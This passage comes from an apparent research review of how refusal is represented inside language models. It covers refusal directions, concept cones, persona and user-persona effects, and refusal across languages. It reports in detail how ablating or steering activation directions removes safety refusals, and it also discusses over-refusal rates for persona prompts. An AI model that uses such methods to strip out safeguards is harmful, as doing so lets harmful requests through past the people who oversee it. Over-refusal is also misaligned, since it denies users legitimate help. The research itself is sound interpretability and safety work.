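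It is also unclear how much the answer depends on the method. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports stable harm directions from 100 labelled examples of each class, but raises the question of whether such methods recover one feature that the model computes or an axis that depends on how researchers extract it. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not generalise to larger models.

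### Danger or wording

Alternatively, the direction may track wording more than danger. An informal experiment posted on an online forum supports this. It used 20 sets of four sentences, varying the topic (such as making a bomb or making a candle) and the grammatical form (command or statement) within each set. Form affected the projection onto the direction far more than danger did, and the harmless version often scored higher than the harmful one.

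Twenty sets is a small sample, and the experiment examined a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found. It derived the direction from contrasting phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", and averaged activations over whole sentences instead of using those at a template token. Arditi and colleagues used only instructions, so any difference between commands and statements should mostly cancel out. The XSTest results also count against a simple version of the wording account, in which the harmfulness direction only detects alarming words. The XSTest questions contain such words, yet at the end of the request the models grouped them with harmless ones.

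There is better evidence that the refusal direction is tied to the wording of the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a refusal direction in a small model into separate latents. Most of these concerned the tone and style of a refusal, but the direction's causal effect came from the only one that promoted the refusal's opening word ("As", or its Chinese equivalent). The study contrasted refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful requests with harmless ones, so the result may not apply to the original direction. But it agrees with the result of the reply inversion task, where the refusal direction affected the model's words without changing its judgement of harm.

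### From detecting harm to refusing

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, also split the single direction in two, one for detecting harm and one for carrying out a refusal, and call the original account an oversimplification. However, they intervene on both together, which gives weaker evidence about what each one represents than an experiment that sets them against each other.

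Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the connection between harm and refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they searched for latents that contribute to refusal. They classed the latents that appeared in every category (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features, and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets with 100 times as many latents reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

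This is good evidence that the harm features help to activate the refusal features, but the labels are less certain, because a latent for danger in general would appear in every category and be labeled a refusal feature. The search also considered only the ten latents in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, so it would have missed any harm features that point elsewhere.

A study of which parts of a layer do which job supports the same order of events. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined 18 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each attention and MLP update, they asked how well a probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts, and how far the update moved the model towards refusing. They measured the second quantity by turning the residual stream into token scores before and after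 the update:

refusal score = log(total weight of refusal words) − log(total weight of compliant words)

refusal writing = refusal score after the update − refusal score before it

Information about harm was easiest to read from attention updates, particularly in early layers, while MLPs near the end of the network contributed most of the refusal signal specific to harmful prompts. To test whether the two are connected, the researchers altered early attention updates, which changed the final refusal score. Restoring the later MLP updates to their original values then removed much of that change, while restoring later attention updates had a substantially smaller effect. The score is somewhat biased towards late layers because it relies on the unembedding, which the model applies only after its last layer. It also measures refusal by the model's words, which may not be the same as its decision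 to refuse.

Models may differ in what information they use to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3-7B and, within each pair, swapped parts of the activations from a small subspace that represents moral content. Swapping more of this subspace kept increasing the change in the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. About three quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal depended on moral content more broadly.

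The angle between two directions doesn't show whether such a connection exists. *HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B varies by layer and that the two directions diverge most in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. But *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) finds similar near-right angles in models that behave in opposite ways. When asked about things that do not exist, Gemma detected the fakes perfectly but usually made up an answer anyway, while Llama refused.

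### Which reading of a linear disposition fits

The evidence best fits the reading that the refusal direction linearly represents the decision to refuse. The direction comes from a template token where activations group by the model's response, and adding it produces refusal without making the model judge a request harmful. It may control only the choice of refusing words, which would make the decision a shallow one. Some evidence also supports a linear representation of the request's harmfulness, but in a different direction, or a family of related directions, at the end of the request.

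A linear link between harmfulness and the decision to refuse has the least support. If refusal depended only on the harmfulness projection h, through the linear link g = ah + b or any other function, two requests with the same h would get the same response. But in Llama 2, over-refused questions score as harmless, as do ordinary questions that the model answers. Refusal must therefore depend on something besides h, unless h misses some harm that the model represents. The shape of the link is also uncertain. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports that steering GPT-OSS-120B along a harmfulness vector shifted its behaviour smoothly, but a smooth response is not necessarily linear. It also reports that the refusal vector had brittle effects, even though it separated prompts best.

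If a learned link connects a model's detection of harm to its decision to refuse, then the disposition to refuse is not just one direction, because training can change the link while leaving the detection and the decision in place. Zhao and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained models further until they accepted harmful requests. The harmfulness score at the end of the request barely changed. At the last template token, adding the difference in activations between the newly accepted harmful requests and harmless ones could still induce refusal, though slightly less strongly with more training. The models had kept a representation of harm and a direction that could cause refusal, but had lost the disposition to refuse.

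A model can also detect that something is wrong with a question without this leading it to refuse. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions that have no possible answer. The models represented this impossibility along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for safety refusals, with an average cosine of 0.087, and they did not simply refuse any of the 50 unanswerable questions in each test.

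## How many directions control refusal

Even if a model's refusal direction represents its decision to refuse, other directions might control that decision just as well. Arditi and colleagues did not search for other directions. Counting directions also requires a rule for when two of them are different. Two vectors separated by a small angle have nearly the same effects, so there is little point in counting them separately. Even vectors at right angles may act through the same step later in the network.

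### A search by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran such a search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They did not average activations. They started from a random vector r, kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted r by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains the weights. At each step, gradient descent computes which small change to r would most reduce a loss, a number that is high when intervening with r fails to have the intended effects. The loss has three weighted parts:

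loss = a·(ablation loss) + b·(addition loss) + c·(retention loss)

The ablation loss is low when the model, with r ablated, gives a high probability to a chosen answer to a harmful request. The addition loss is low when the model, with r added at one layer, gives a high probability to a chosen refusal of a harmless request. The retention loss measures how much the ablation changes the model's predictions on harmless requests. The search therefore selects directly for vectors that are necessary and sufficient for refusal and specific to it.

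The losses are not interchangeable. In Llama 3 8B, a direction optimised only to induce refusal was much less effective at suppressing it, so a direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary for it.

The optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as the mean difference and had fewer side effects. Ablating the mean difference lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Ablating the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points, and the drop was smaller in all seven models. Part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore probably came from other information in the mean difference rather than from the loss of refusal. The remaining drop could be because ablation also reduces the model's general caution.

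In Qwen2.5 7B, only one mean difference passed the selection rules from the original experiment, but gradient descent found many other refusal directions. A short list of candidates can therefore wrongly suggest that a model has only one refusal direction.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues next looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of all the non-negative combinations of several basis vectors at right angles to each other:

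r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The cone is a quarter of a plane when there are two basis vectors, and is shaped like the corner of a room when there are three. The search adjusts all the basis vectors together, computing the losses on random vectors from inside the cone and on the basis vectors. The basis vectors are included separately because they are the edges of the cone, where the effect tends to fail first.

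To measure how well a cone controls refusal, the researchers drew 256 vectors from it at random and ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the weakest vectors in a cone had much less effect on refusal as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the decline was already steep at five. The larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream leaves room for more directions. The residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

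The number five depends on how weak a vector's effect can be before the vector no longer counts, and on which effect the researcher tests, so it is not a count of mechanisms. In the Qwen2.5 models, most vectors from high-dimensional cones could still induce refusal when added, even where many of them no longer suppressed it when ablated.

### Two directions with one readout

A simplified model, which is only an illustration, shows how a cone can arise. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are unit vectors at right angles, and the model refuses whenever

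b₁·x + b₂·x > 4

This rule is the model's readout, the function that later layers use to turn activations into a decision. Suppose a harmful request produces x = (3, 3), where the two numbers are the projections onto b₁ and b₂. Their sum is 6, so the model refuses. Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 3) and ablating b₂ leaves (3, 0). In both cases the sum falls to 3 and the model no longer refuses. Ablating either direction therefore stops refusal without changing the projection onto the other, even though the model has only one readout.

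The directions between b₁ and b₂ work too. Ablating the one halfway between them, (b₁ + b₂)/√2, leaves (0, 0). For a direction at an angle θ from b₁ towards b₂, the sum after ablation is 3 − 3 sin 2θ, which stays between 0 and 3 throughout the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. This quarter is a two-dimensional concept cone, although the model's decision depends on a single number.

The example also shows why the coefficients cannot be negative. The projection of (3, 3) onto (b₁ − b₂)/√2 is zero, so ablating this direction changes nothing and the model still refuses. Adding it to a harmless prompt raises one projection and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. The researchers likewise exclude negative coefficients because these could introduce opposing effects.

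The weaker effect of ablation in larger cones is also consistent with a single readout. If the readout sums projections of 3 onto each of N basis vectors, ablating one basis vector removes only 1/N of the sum, while ablating the vector in the middle of the cone removes all of it. In a five-dimensional cone, ablating one basis vector would remove 20% of the sum, which may not be enough to stop the model from refusing. The decline in the experiments therefore does not show that the search had run out of separate mechanisms. Real networks are more complicated than this, and nobody has shown that their readout is a sum, but finding a cone doesn't rule it out.

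### Independence through the layers

Ablating one direction leaves the projection onto a perpendicular direction unchanged only at that layer, because later layers compute new outputs from the altered activations. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by finding a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference and ablating each in turn. Ablating either direction weakened the expression of the other in later layers. Perpendicular directions are therefore not necessarily independent, as Park and colleagues had argued.

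The researchers therefore proposed a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x_l, r) is the same with and without ablation of v

cos(x_l, v) is the same with and without ablation of r

Here x_l is the activation at layer l, and the cosine measures how strongly the activation expresses each direction. To find independent directions, the researchers added a fourth loss that penalises any change in these cosines. They found a refusal direction independent of the mean difference, then another independent of both, and so on. Each one suppressed refusal better than a random vector, but later ones were less effective. The researchers suggest that either each new constraint makes the search harder or the model contains only a few such directions. Results varied a lot between runs, so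 they trained several candidates for each direction and kept the one that worked best on validation prompts.

They enforced independence only over the first 90% of the layers, because enforcing it close to the output constrained what the model could write. Independence must end by the output in any case if ablating either direction changes whether the model refuses, because both directions then affect the same output. In the example above, b₁ and b₂ are independent until the model adds them. Representational independence can show that two signals stay separate through most of the network, but not that they lead to separate decisions.

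Ablating several independent directions together had a larger effect than ablating one. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each added direction. With four or more, it exceeded the effect of ablating the mean difference, although gains beyond four were small. Ablating several mean differences from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions are not just noisy copies of one vector.

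The gain from joint ablation does not prove the researchers' conclusion that the directions belong to different mechanisms. Suppose a more blatant request produces (5, 5) in the example. Ablating either direction alone leaves a sum of 5, which is still above 4, so stopping the refusal requires ablating both. Joint ablation therefore does better even though there is only one readout. Different prompts might also depend on different directions, in which case ablating more of them would cover more prompts.

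The researchers also acknowledge as a limitation that they optimised every direction on the same target answers and refusals. They generated those targets by intervening with the mean difference. The search therefore rewarded vectors that reproduce the original refusal direction's effects and was unlikely to find a direction for a very different kind of refusal. It also cannot rule out other, undiscovered regions that control refusal.

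### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examines refusals made for different reasons. A model may decline because the request is harmful, or because the model has no body, cannot open a file or does not know what the user is referring to. The study used prompts from four datasets to compute 11 directions in each of three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

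Six of the directions concern safety or content policy. They come from two general sets of unsafe prompts and from prompts about hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits and come from requests for things it cannot do and questions that treat it as a person. Two more come from requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. According to the study's appendix, the last direction contrasts the unsafe prompts in XSTest with harmless ones that look similar. The study calls it an over-refusal direction, but this contrast makes it closer to a safety direction than the name suggests.

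In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They ranged from −0.06, between the incomplete-request and XSTest directions, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for capability limits and unclear requests. Directions recomputed from other prompts in the same category had an average cosine above 0.95 with the originals, so sampling error does not explain the differences.

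Topic is another possible explanation, since requests about crime and requests for a drawing differ in topic as well as in the reason for refusing. The researchers sorted the prompts into 18 topics and found that every refusal category covered many of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, recomputed the directions and steered Gemma with them. After they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing its abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted refusals toward the intended kind by only 4 to 7 out of 50, and two produced no such shift. The directions seem to depend on the reason for refusing, but the evidence is uneven.

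These contrasts still combine the reason for refusing with the decision to refuse, just as the original contrast combined harmfulness with refusal. One of the study's checks suggests that they mostly capture the reason. The researchers computed a direction from harmless requests that Gemma refused and harmless requests that it answered. Its average cosine similarity with the usual direction, computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, was only about 0.1. If both directions mainly captured a common decision to refuse, the similarity should be much higher. This result fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations near the end of the template group by the model's response, although that work used different models.

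### Steering at lower strengths

The study then steered each model along each of its 11 directions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the steering strengths used in the main results, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost every prompt, harmful or harmless. The study concludes that the directions act as one shared control for refusal.

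That comparison cannot distinguish between directions once a model refuses every prompt, even if they represent different things. An appendix gives results for Gemma at lower strengths, where the two groups of directions have different effects.

| Steering strength | Capability and unclear-request directions: harmful prompts refused | Same directions: harmless prompts refused | Safety and policy directions: harmful prompts refused | Same directions: harmless prompts refused |
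|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–95% | 20–24% | 93–97% | 21–29% |
| 30 | 91–96% | 38–40% | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% | 100% | 98–100% |

At a strength of 30, the share of harmless prompts the model refuses differs by up to 44 percentage points between directions. The directions could still all act on one control, if some affect it more strongly than others. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts at a strength of 60. The crime direction produced almost the same refusal rates, 98% and 66%, at a strength of 30.

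But such matches are easy to find. Refusal of harmful prompts was near its maximum at every strength in the table, so some strength will nearly always give two directions about the same pair of rates. A better test would include strengths at which both rates are well below 100%. The steered results may also not be comparable with the baseline. Adding a refusal direction at the weakest strength, 10, left over-refusal at 20–29%, well under the 50% that the unsteered model should show, yet steering towards refusal should not make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts.

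The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. The researchers used a language model to sort the refusals produced by steering according to the reason given, with 25 prompts for each direction. Gemma cited its nature or abilities in every refusal under the treated-as-a-person direction, and said that the request was unclear in 76% of those under the incomplete-request direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the treated-as-a-person direction replied that an AI assistant is not capable of stealing. By contrast, when Arditi and colleagues added a direction derived from harmful prompts, a model declined on ethical grounds to write an essay in favour of lowering the voting age.

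This pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama and Qwen, the treated-as-a-person direction most often produced refusals that cited safety. The evidence for the idea that these directions change how a model refuses, but not whether it does, therefore comes mainly from Gemma.

### A shared core

Directions can point different ways and still act alike if they have a component in common. As a second illustration, let c be a unit vector for this shared core, and let u₁ and u₂ be unit vectors at right angles to c and to each other. Two refusal directions could then be

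r₁ = 0.7c + 0.71u₁

r₂ = 0.7c + 0.71u₂

The coefficient 0.71 is √0.51 rounded, so each direction has length 1. The cosine between them is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, a typical value in Gemma. Steering by α along either direction moves the activation by 0.7α along the core. If only the core determines whether the model refuses, r₁ and r₂ have the same effect on the refusal rate. The parts along u₁ and u₂ could still affect how the refusal sounds.

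r₁ and r₂ can be interchangeable under steering and still be poor directions to ablate. Suppose the activation for a refused request lies entirely along the core, so x = c. Its projection onto r₁ is 0.7, so ablating r₁ subtracts 0.7r₁, of which 0.49 lies along c. This leaves 51% of the original activation along the core, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing.

Averaging the directions from many categories should work better, because it keeps the core and dilutes everything else. If n directions each have the same 0.7 overlap with the core and are otherwise unrelated, ablating their average leaves a fraction 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49n) of the component along the core, which is 34% for two directions and 9% for eleven.

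*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to look for such a core. For each category, the researchers ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with an average of the ten highest-ranked latents also increased refusal, although its effects varied more between categories. The study describes the structure as a small core of latents shared by all categories and a long tail of latents specific to one or a few.

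The size of this core is uncertain. The study reports that 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 latents, depending on the layer, were the same in all 11 categories. Its other tables contradict this, because they show that some pairs of categories share only 731 to 787 latents, and all 11 categories can't share more than any two of them do. The overlap between pairs is still large, but a list of 1,000 latents is a hundred times longer than the one used for steering, and many of the latents on it may have little influence on refusal.

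It is also unclear what the shared latents represent. A language model labelled the main ones from the prompts that activated them most, and its labels describe kinds of request, such as defamation or impossible knowledge, more than a decision to refuse. The labels also changed with the data, and the same latent received a label about malware on crime prompts but a label about transcribing media on prompts that exceed a model's abilities.

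### Ablation across categories

If the second illustration is right, a direction from one category will often fail to suppress refusals, and a mixture will do better. To test both predictions, the study took prompts from all 11 categories that each model had refused and counted how many the model no longer refused after ablation.

Directions from single categories mostly transferred poorly. In Gemma, ten of the 11 directions stopped at most 4% of refusals, and the crime direction stopped 14.1%. In Llama, the directions stopped between 14% and about 40%. In Qwen, eight stopped less than 13%, but the crime direction, one of the two general safety directions and the XSTest direction each stopped roughly half of refusals or more.

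A direction computed from an unfiltered mixture of prompts from all 11 categories stopped, on average over five samples, 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma. The main results also report figures of 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% for a direction described as this mixture, but according to the appendix, those figures come from other directions. The Qwen figure is for a direction computed from a single dataset of safety prompts, WildGuardMix. The Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five samples from a mixture that the researchers had filtered for clear refusals.

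The prediction therefore holds only in part. In Gemma, mixing did much better than any single category. In Llama it did about as well as the best one, and in Qwen it did worse than three of them. Each sample contained only 33 refused prompts, and in Qwen the result ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on which prompts were in the sample, so some of these mixtures probably gave poor estimates.

The WildGuardMix direction is better evidence for a shared core. It was derived without any prompts about missing information or the model's limits, but it still stopped 76% of refusals of such prompts in Qwen and 53% in Llama. In Gemma it stopped only 25% of them, compared with 96% of refusals in the safety and policy categories. How much different kinds of refusal have in common seems to depend on the model.

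According to the main text, ablating a safety direction removed nearly all safety refusals and left many other refusals in place. But in the accompanying table, ablating the general safety direction stopped only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma, so the two results can't come from the same direction. The direction in the main text is unnamed, but its results resemble those of the WildGuardMix direction just described, which would explain the discrepancy. The general safety direction in the table also comes from WildGuardMix, but with different prompts.

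If two selections of prompts from one dataset can differ this much, a failed ablation is poor evidence that a category of refusal has its own mechanism. The ablated vector may have missed too much of the core. Wollschläger and colleagues chose among many mean differences by their effects and found one that suppressed most refusals of harmful requests in the same Gemma 2 9B model.

### Several inputs and dormant backups

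The evidence so far concerns finished chat models. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, instead examined what changes when a model learns new refusals. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refused plain harmful requests, and trained it further to refuse requests disguised as fiction or role play. They then compared its activations on the same prompts before and after, and fitted a linear map from the old activation x to the new one:

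new activation ≈ Wx + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. A singular value decomposition of W − I splits the change into orthogonal directions, ordered by how much of the change each explains. The number of directions needed to explain a fixed share of the change measures how many dimensions it has.

After supervised fine-tuning, a single direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number needed then peaked near layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer, whereas after DPO it continued to rise. The researchers suspect this is because preference pairs lead to more varied outputs. A simpler explanation may be that the two models learned different tasks. According to the appendix, the supervised model learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, while the DPO model learned to write whole answers, and a one-word label needs less variety at the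 last layer than a whole answer does.

In later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal about as well as a direction found by the original method. Ablating it removed the trained model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of the disguise. One responded to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical" and counted against refusal. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and counted slightly in favour. Ablating a third stopped the model from refusing one family of disguised requests but not others.

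This resembles the readout in the first illustration, where several inputs contribute to one dominant quantity. Pan and colleagues go further and suggest that a subspace of several directions represents refusal, because directions nearly perpendicular to the usual one could also predict it. But for this comparison they took the best of 100 directions at each layer, and a direction that predicts refusal may not cause it. Their interpretation of the smaller directions relies heavily on one handwritten prompt. Their method detects only what the extra training changed, so it misses whatever the model already used for refusal.

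Some components may also contribute to refusal only when others fail. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of SAE latents whose ablation made the model stop refusing. Across 861 harmful prompts, they found 2,538 latents in such sets in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Of these, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter.

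When the researchers repeated the experiment without ablating the inactive latents, the number of prompts on which the model stopped refusing fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They infer that ablating the active latents caused inactive ones in later layers to switch on and restore the refusal. Other researchers have called this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

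Any count of refusal components based on normal activity misses dormant latents, which become active only after an intervention. These latents are weaker evidence for additional directions. Prakash and colleagues began their search with the latents most closely aligned with a single refusal direction, so a dormant latent might restore the activation along that direction rather than provide a different route to refusal. If so, ablating the direction at every layer, as in the original experiment, would also remove the dormant latent's contribution. It is also unclear how many of these latents are specific to refusal, since most had labels related to programming or punctuation.

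### What "single" can still mean

One vector is enough to suppress or induce refusal, as the original experiment demonstrated and these studies confirm for refusals of harmful requests. But every vector inside a concept cone can do this to some degree, and some of these vectors are at right angles to each other, so the phrase "single direction" is wrong if it means that only one vector controls refusal.

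It can also mean that refusal has a single readout, however many signals feed into it. Alternatively, a model could have separate mechanisms that can each cause refusal on their own. Suppose it refuses whenever b₁·x > 2 or b₂·x > 2. For a request with x = (3, 3), ablating b₁ leaves (0, 3), and the model still refuses because of b₂. Preventing refusal would require ablating both directions. In small cones, ablating a single basis vector does work, which fits a shared readout better, at least for the prompts where this succeeds. The prompts that require joint ablation fit either account.

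Steering with weak pushes could distinguish the two more directly. For example, adding 2.5 along each direction to a harmless prompt with x = (0, 0) gives a sum of 5. With the readout from the first illustration, the model would refuse, although neither push would be enough alone. If two mechanisms each required a projection above 4 instead, the model would answer. The experiment should use representationally independent directions, so that pushing one does not also push the other.

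Even if a single direction controls refusals of harmful requests, it need not control every other way of declining. In Gemma, ablating a direction removed nearly all safety refusals but left most replies that cite missing information or the model's own limits. The direction may have been a poor estimate of a core that both kinds of refusal share. But "I can't help with that" and "I don't understand the question" may also come from partly different processes, even though a classifier counts both as refusals.

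## When the effect depends on persona, language and reasoning

Most of the experiments so far sent single English requests to chat models that answer straight away. The refusal direction may have a different effect when the model plays a character, reads another language or writes out its reasoning before it answers. If so, refusal is conditional because the direction's effect depends on other variables in the model. Researchers also use "conditional" for a technique that steers a model only when its activations pass a test. The researchers write this test themselves, and the model's weights need not contain anything like it.

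### A persona that suppresses refusal

A persona is the character that a chat model presents in its answers, such as a patient tutor or a rude one. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested how personas affect refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model system prompts that told it to show a trait or its opposite and kept the runs where the answers fitted the instruction. They then computed a difference in means at the last token of the prompt to get a kind of persona vector, a direction for a character trait. As a check, they did the same for four pairs of opposing traits, such as hostile and patient. The two directions in a pair changed the tone of the answers in roughly opposite ways, even though they were computed separately.

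In the main experiment, Zhong and Li added a direction for a "compliant" persona at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal, either by adding a refusal direction or by ablating the persona direction at a single layer.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B: refused | Qwen2.5 7B: refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
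| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
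| Persona added, random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Refusal was recoverable at late layers but not at earlier ones. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, and that the persona determines in the late layers whether that signal reaches the answer.

Part of this pattern follows from where they added the persona direction. Ablation at layer 18 can't remove a vector that enters at layer 20. Ablation at layer 20 comes immediately after the addition and cancels it. If h is the activation, d the persona's unit vector and α the size of the push, ablation turns h + αd into

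h + αd − ((h + αd)·d)d = h − (h·d)d

and α has disappeared. The recovery to 96.8% therefore shows little more than that Llama refuses again once the push is gone. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Two layers after the push, removing one direction still restored most refusals, so the effect still depended mainly on that direction. By layer 24 it had partly spread into other components of the activations.

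The refusal direction was also added at layer 14, before the persona, and at layer 22, after it, so the difference between early and late additions may depend on order as much as depth. Adding the persona earlier, for example at layer 10, would separate the two. If the layers where ablation restores refusal stayed around 20 to 22, the gate would be a property of the model. If they moved earlier, they would mostly reflect where the persona was added.

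The failure of the early addition is also hard to interpret. In Llama, 95.8% of the resulting answers counted as compliance, but their average score for harmful information was 0.01, lower than the unsteered model's 0.05, so they were probably not ordinary compliant answers. Zhong and Li accept that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on the persona ablations.

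They also argue that the persona does not simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But the persona push was three times a reference length. In Llama it lowers the refusal projection by 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 of that length, so some direct cancellation is possible. The push also damaged the output. Llama's answers were labeled incoherent or otherwise degenerate 56% of the time, though the label is unreliable, since 26% of unsteered Qwen's answers also received it.

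Personas can affect refusal without any steering. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured over-refusal on prompts that included sociodemographic personas, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of refusal. The persona "Black" had a coefficient of 2.62 and "White" 2.18, which multiply the odds by about 14 and 9 relative to the baseline. The persona "man" had a coefficient of 0.06 and made almost no difference. The choice of model had the largest effect. These results are behavioural, so they don't show whether the personas act through the mechanism that Zhong and Li propose.

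### Who the model takes the user to be

A model may also represent the person it is talking to. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, divides this representation into the user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs, each with its own subcategories. The paper finds coherent subspaces of a few dimensions, and no single direction for the user in general. Earlier work on the mechanism had usually treated a user persona as a single direction.

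On a line, a user's whole profile is one number. In a subspace with basis vectors u₁, …, u_k, it is a list of k numbers:

user profile = (u₁·x, u₂·x, …, u_k·x)

With the longer list, a model can represent two users as equally expert but with different intentions. If refusal depends on intent, a single direction that mixes expertise with intent would predict refusal poorly for expert users with good intentions.

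Projections onto directions within these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse individual prompts, and interventions along those directions changed the user profile that the model inferred. Both findings are consistent with the inferred profile influencing refusal, but neither establishes that it does. The profile could predict refusal only because it reflects the content of the request, and changing the profile might not change whether the model refuses.

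### From English to other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts from the original experiment into 13 languages. They call a language safety-aligned if the model already refuses most harmful requests in it. The three models they examined most closely answered between 0.4% and 9.6% of harmful requests in English and between 57% and 83% in Yoruba.

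Ablating the English refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in every safety-aligned language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and the models then answered about 90% or more of harmful requests. The direction therefore cannot depend on particular English words such as "sorry". Adding the direction made the models refuse nearly everything in most languages, but Yoruba was again an exception, with Gemma 2 9B still answering 28% of harmful requests, down from 58%.

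Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel. They attribute the missing refusals to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which they measured with the silhouette score. If a is an activation's average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group, then

silhouette = (b − a)/max(a, b)

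The average is close to 1 when the groups are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the four other languages measured. Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), although Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. So separation measured this way can't be the whole explanation.

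Another possibility is that harmful requests in some languages have too small a projection onto r to trigger refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the projection exceeds 4. In English, the average projection is 6 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. In another language, the averages are 3 and 1. The mean differences are 5r and 2r, so both languages give the same refusal direction. But the model refuses harmful requests only in English, because those in the other language stay below 4.

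Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found evidence for this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, linear probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even where the models often answered the harmful ones. The activations for the harmful requests did not project far enough onto the English refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' accuracy approached chance in late layers, so the representation of harm seems to fail in these languages too. However, Ifebi and colleagues used one fixed refusal threshold instead of measuring each model's own.

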